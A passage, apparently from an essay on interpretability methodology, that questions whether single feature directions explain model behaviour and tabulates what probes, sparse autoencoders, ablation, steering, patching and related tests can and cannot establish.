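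The direction may also not be the right unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues note that independently trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same larger subspaces. A replication should therefore test whether the same pattern of effects appears across tasks, even if the features differ.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is present in a readable form | Whether the model uses it |
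| Sparse autoencoder | There are candidate features that nobody specified in advance | Whether later layers read them |
| Ablation | The model does worse at a task without the feature | Whether the edit caused general damage or, if nothing changed, whether other components compensated |
| Steering | A direction can change the output | Whether the model normally uses it that way |
| Patching or swapping | Replacing one value with another redirects the answer | Whether the change took a route the model normally uses |
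| The same swap in matched tasks | Which tasks respond to the change at those layers | Whether the tasks differ only in difficulty |
| Double dissociation | The tasks don't simply depend on different amounts of one signal | How the signals are connected |
| Trained map to an algorithm | Researchers can control the network as if it ran the algorithm | Whether the fit comes from the network or from the map |
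| Swaps with new rules and contents | The feature works in combinations that researchers didn't use to find it | How far this extends to other combinations |
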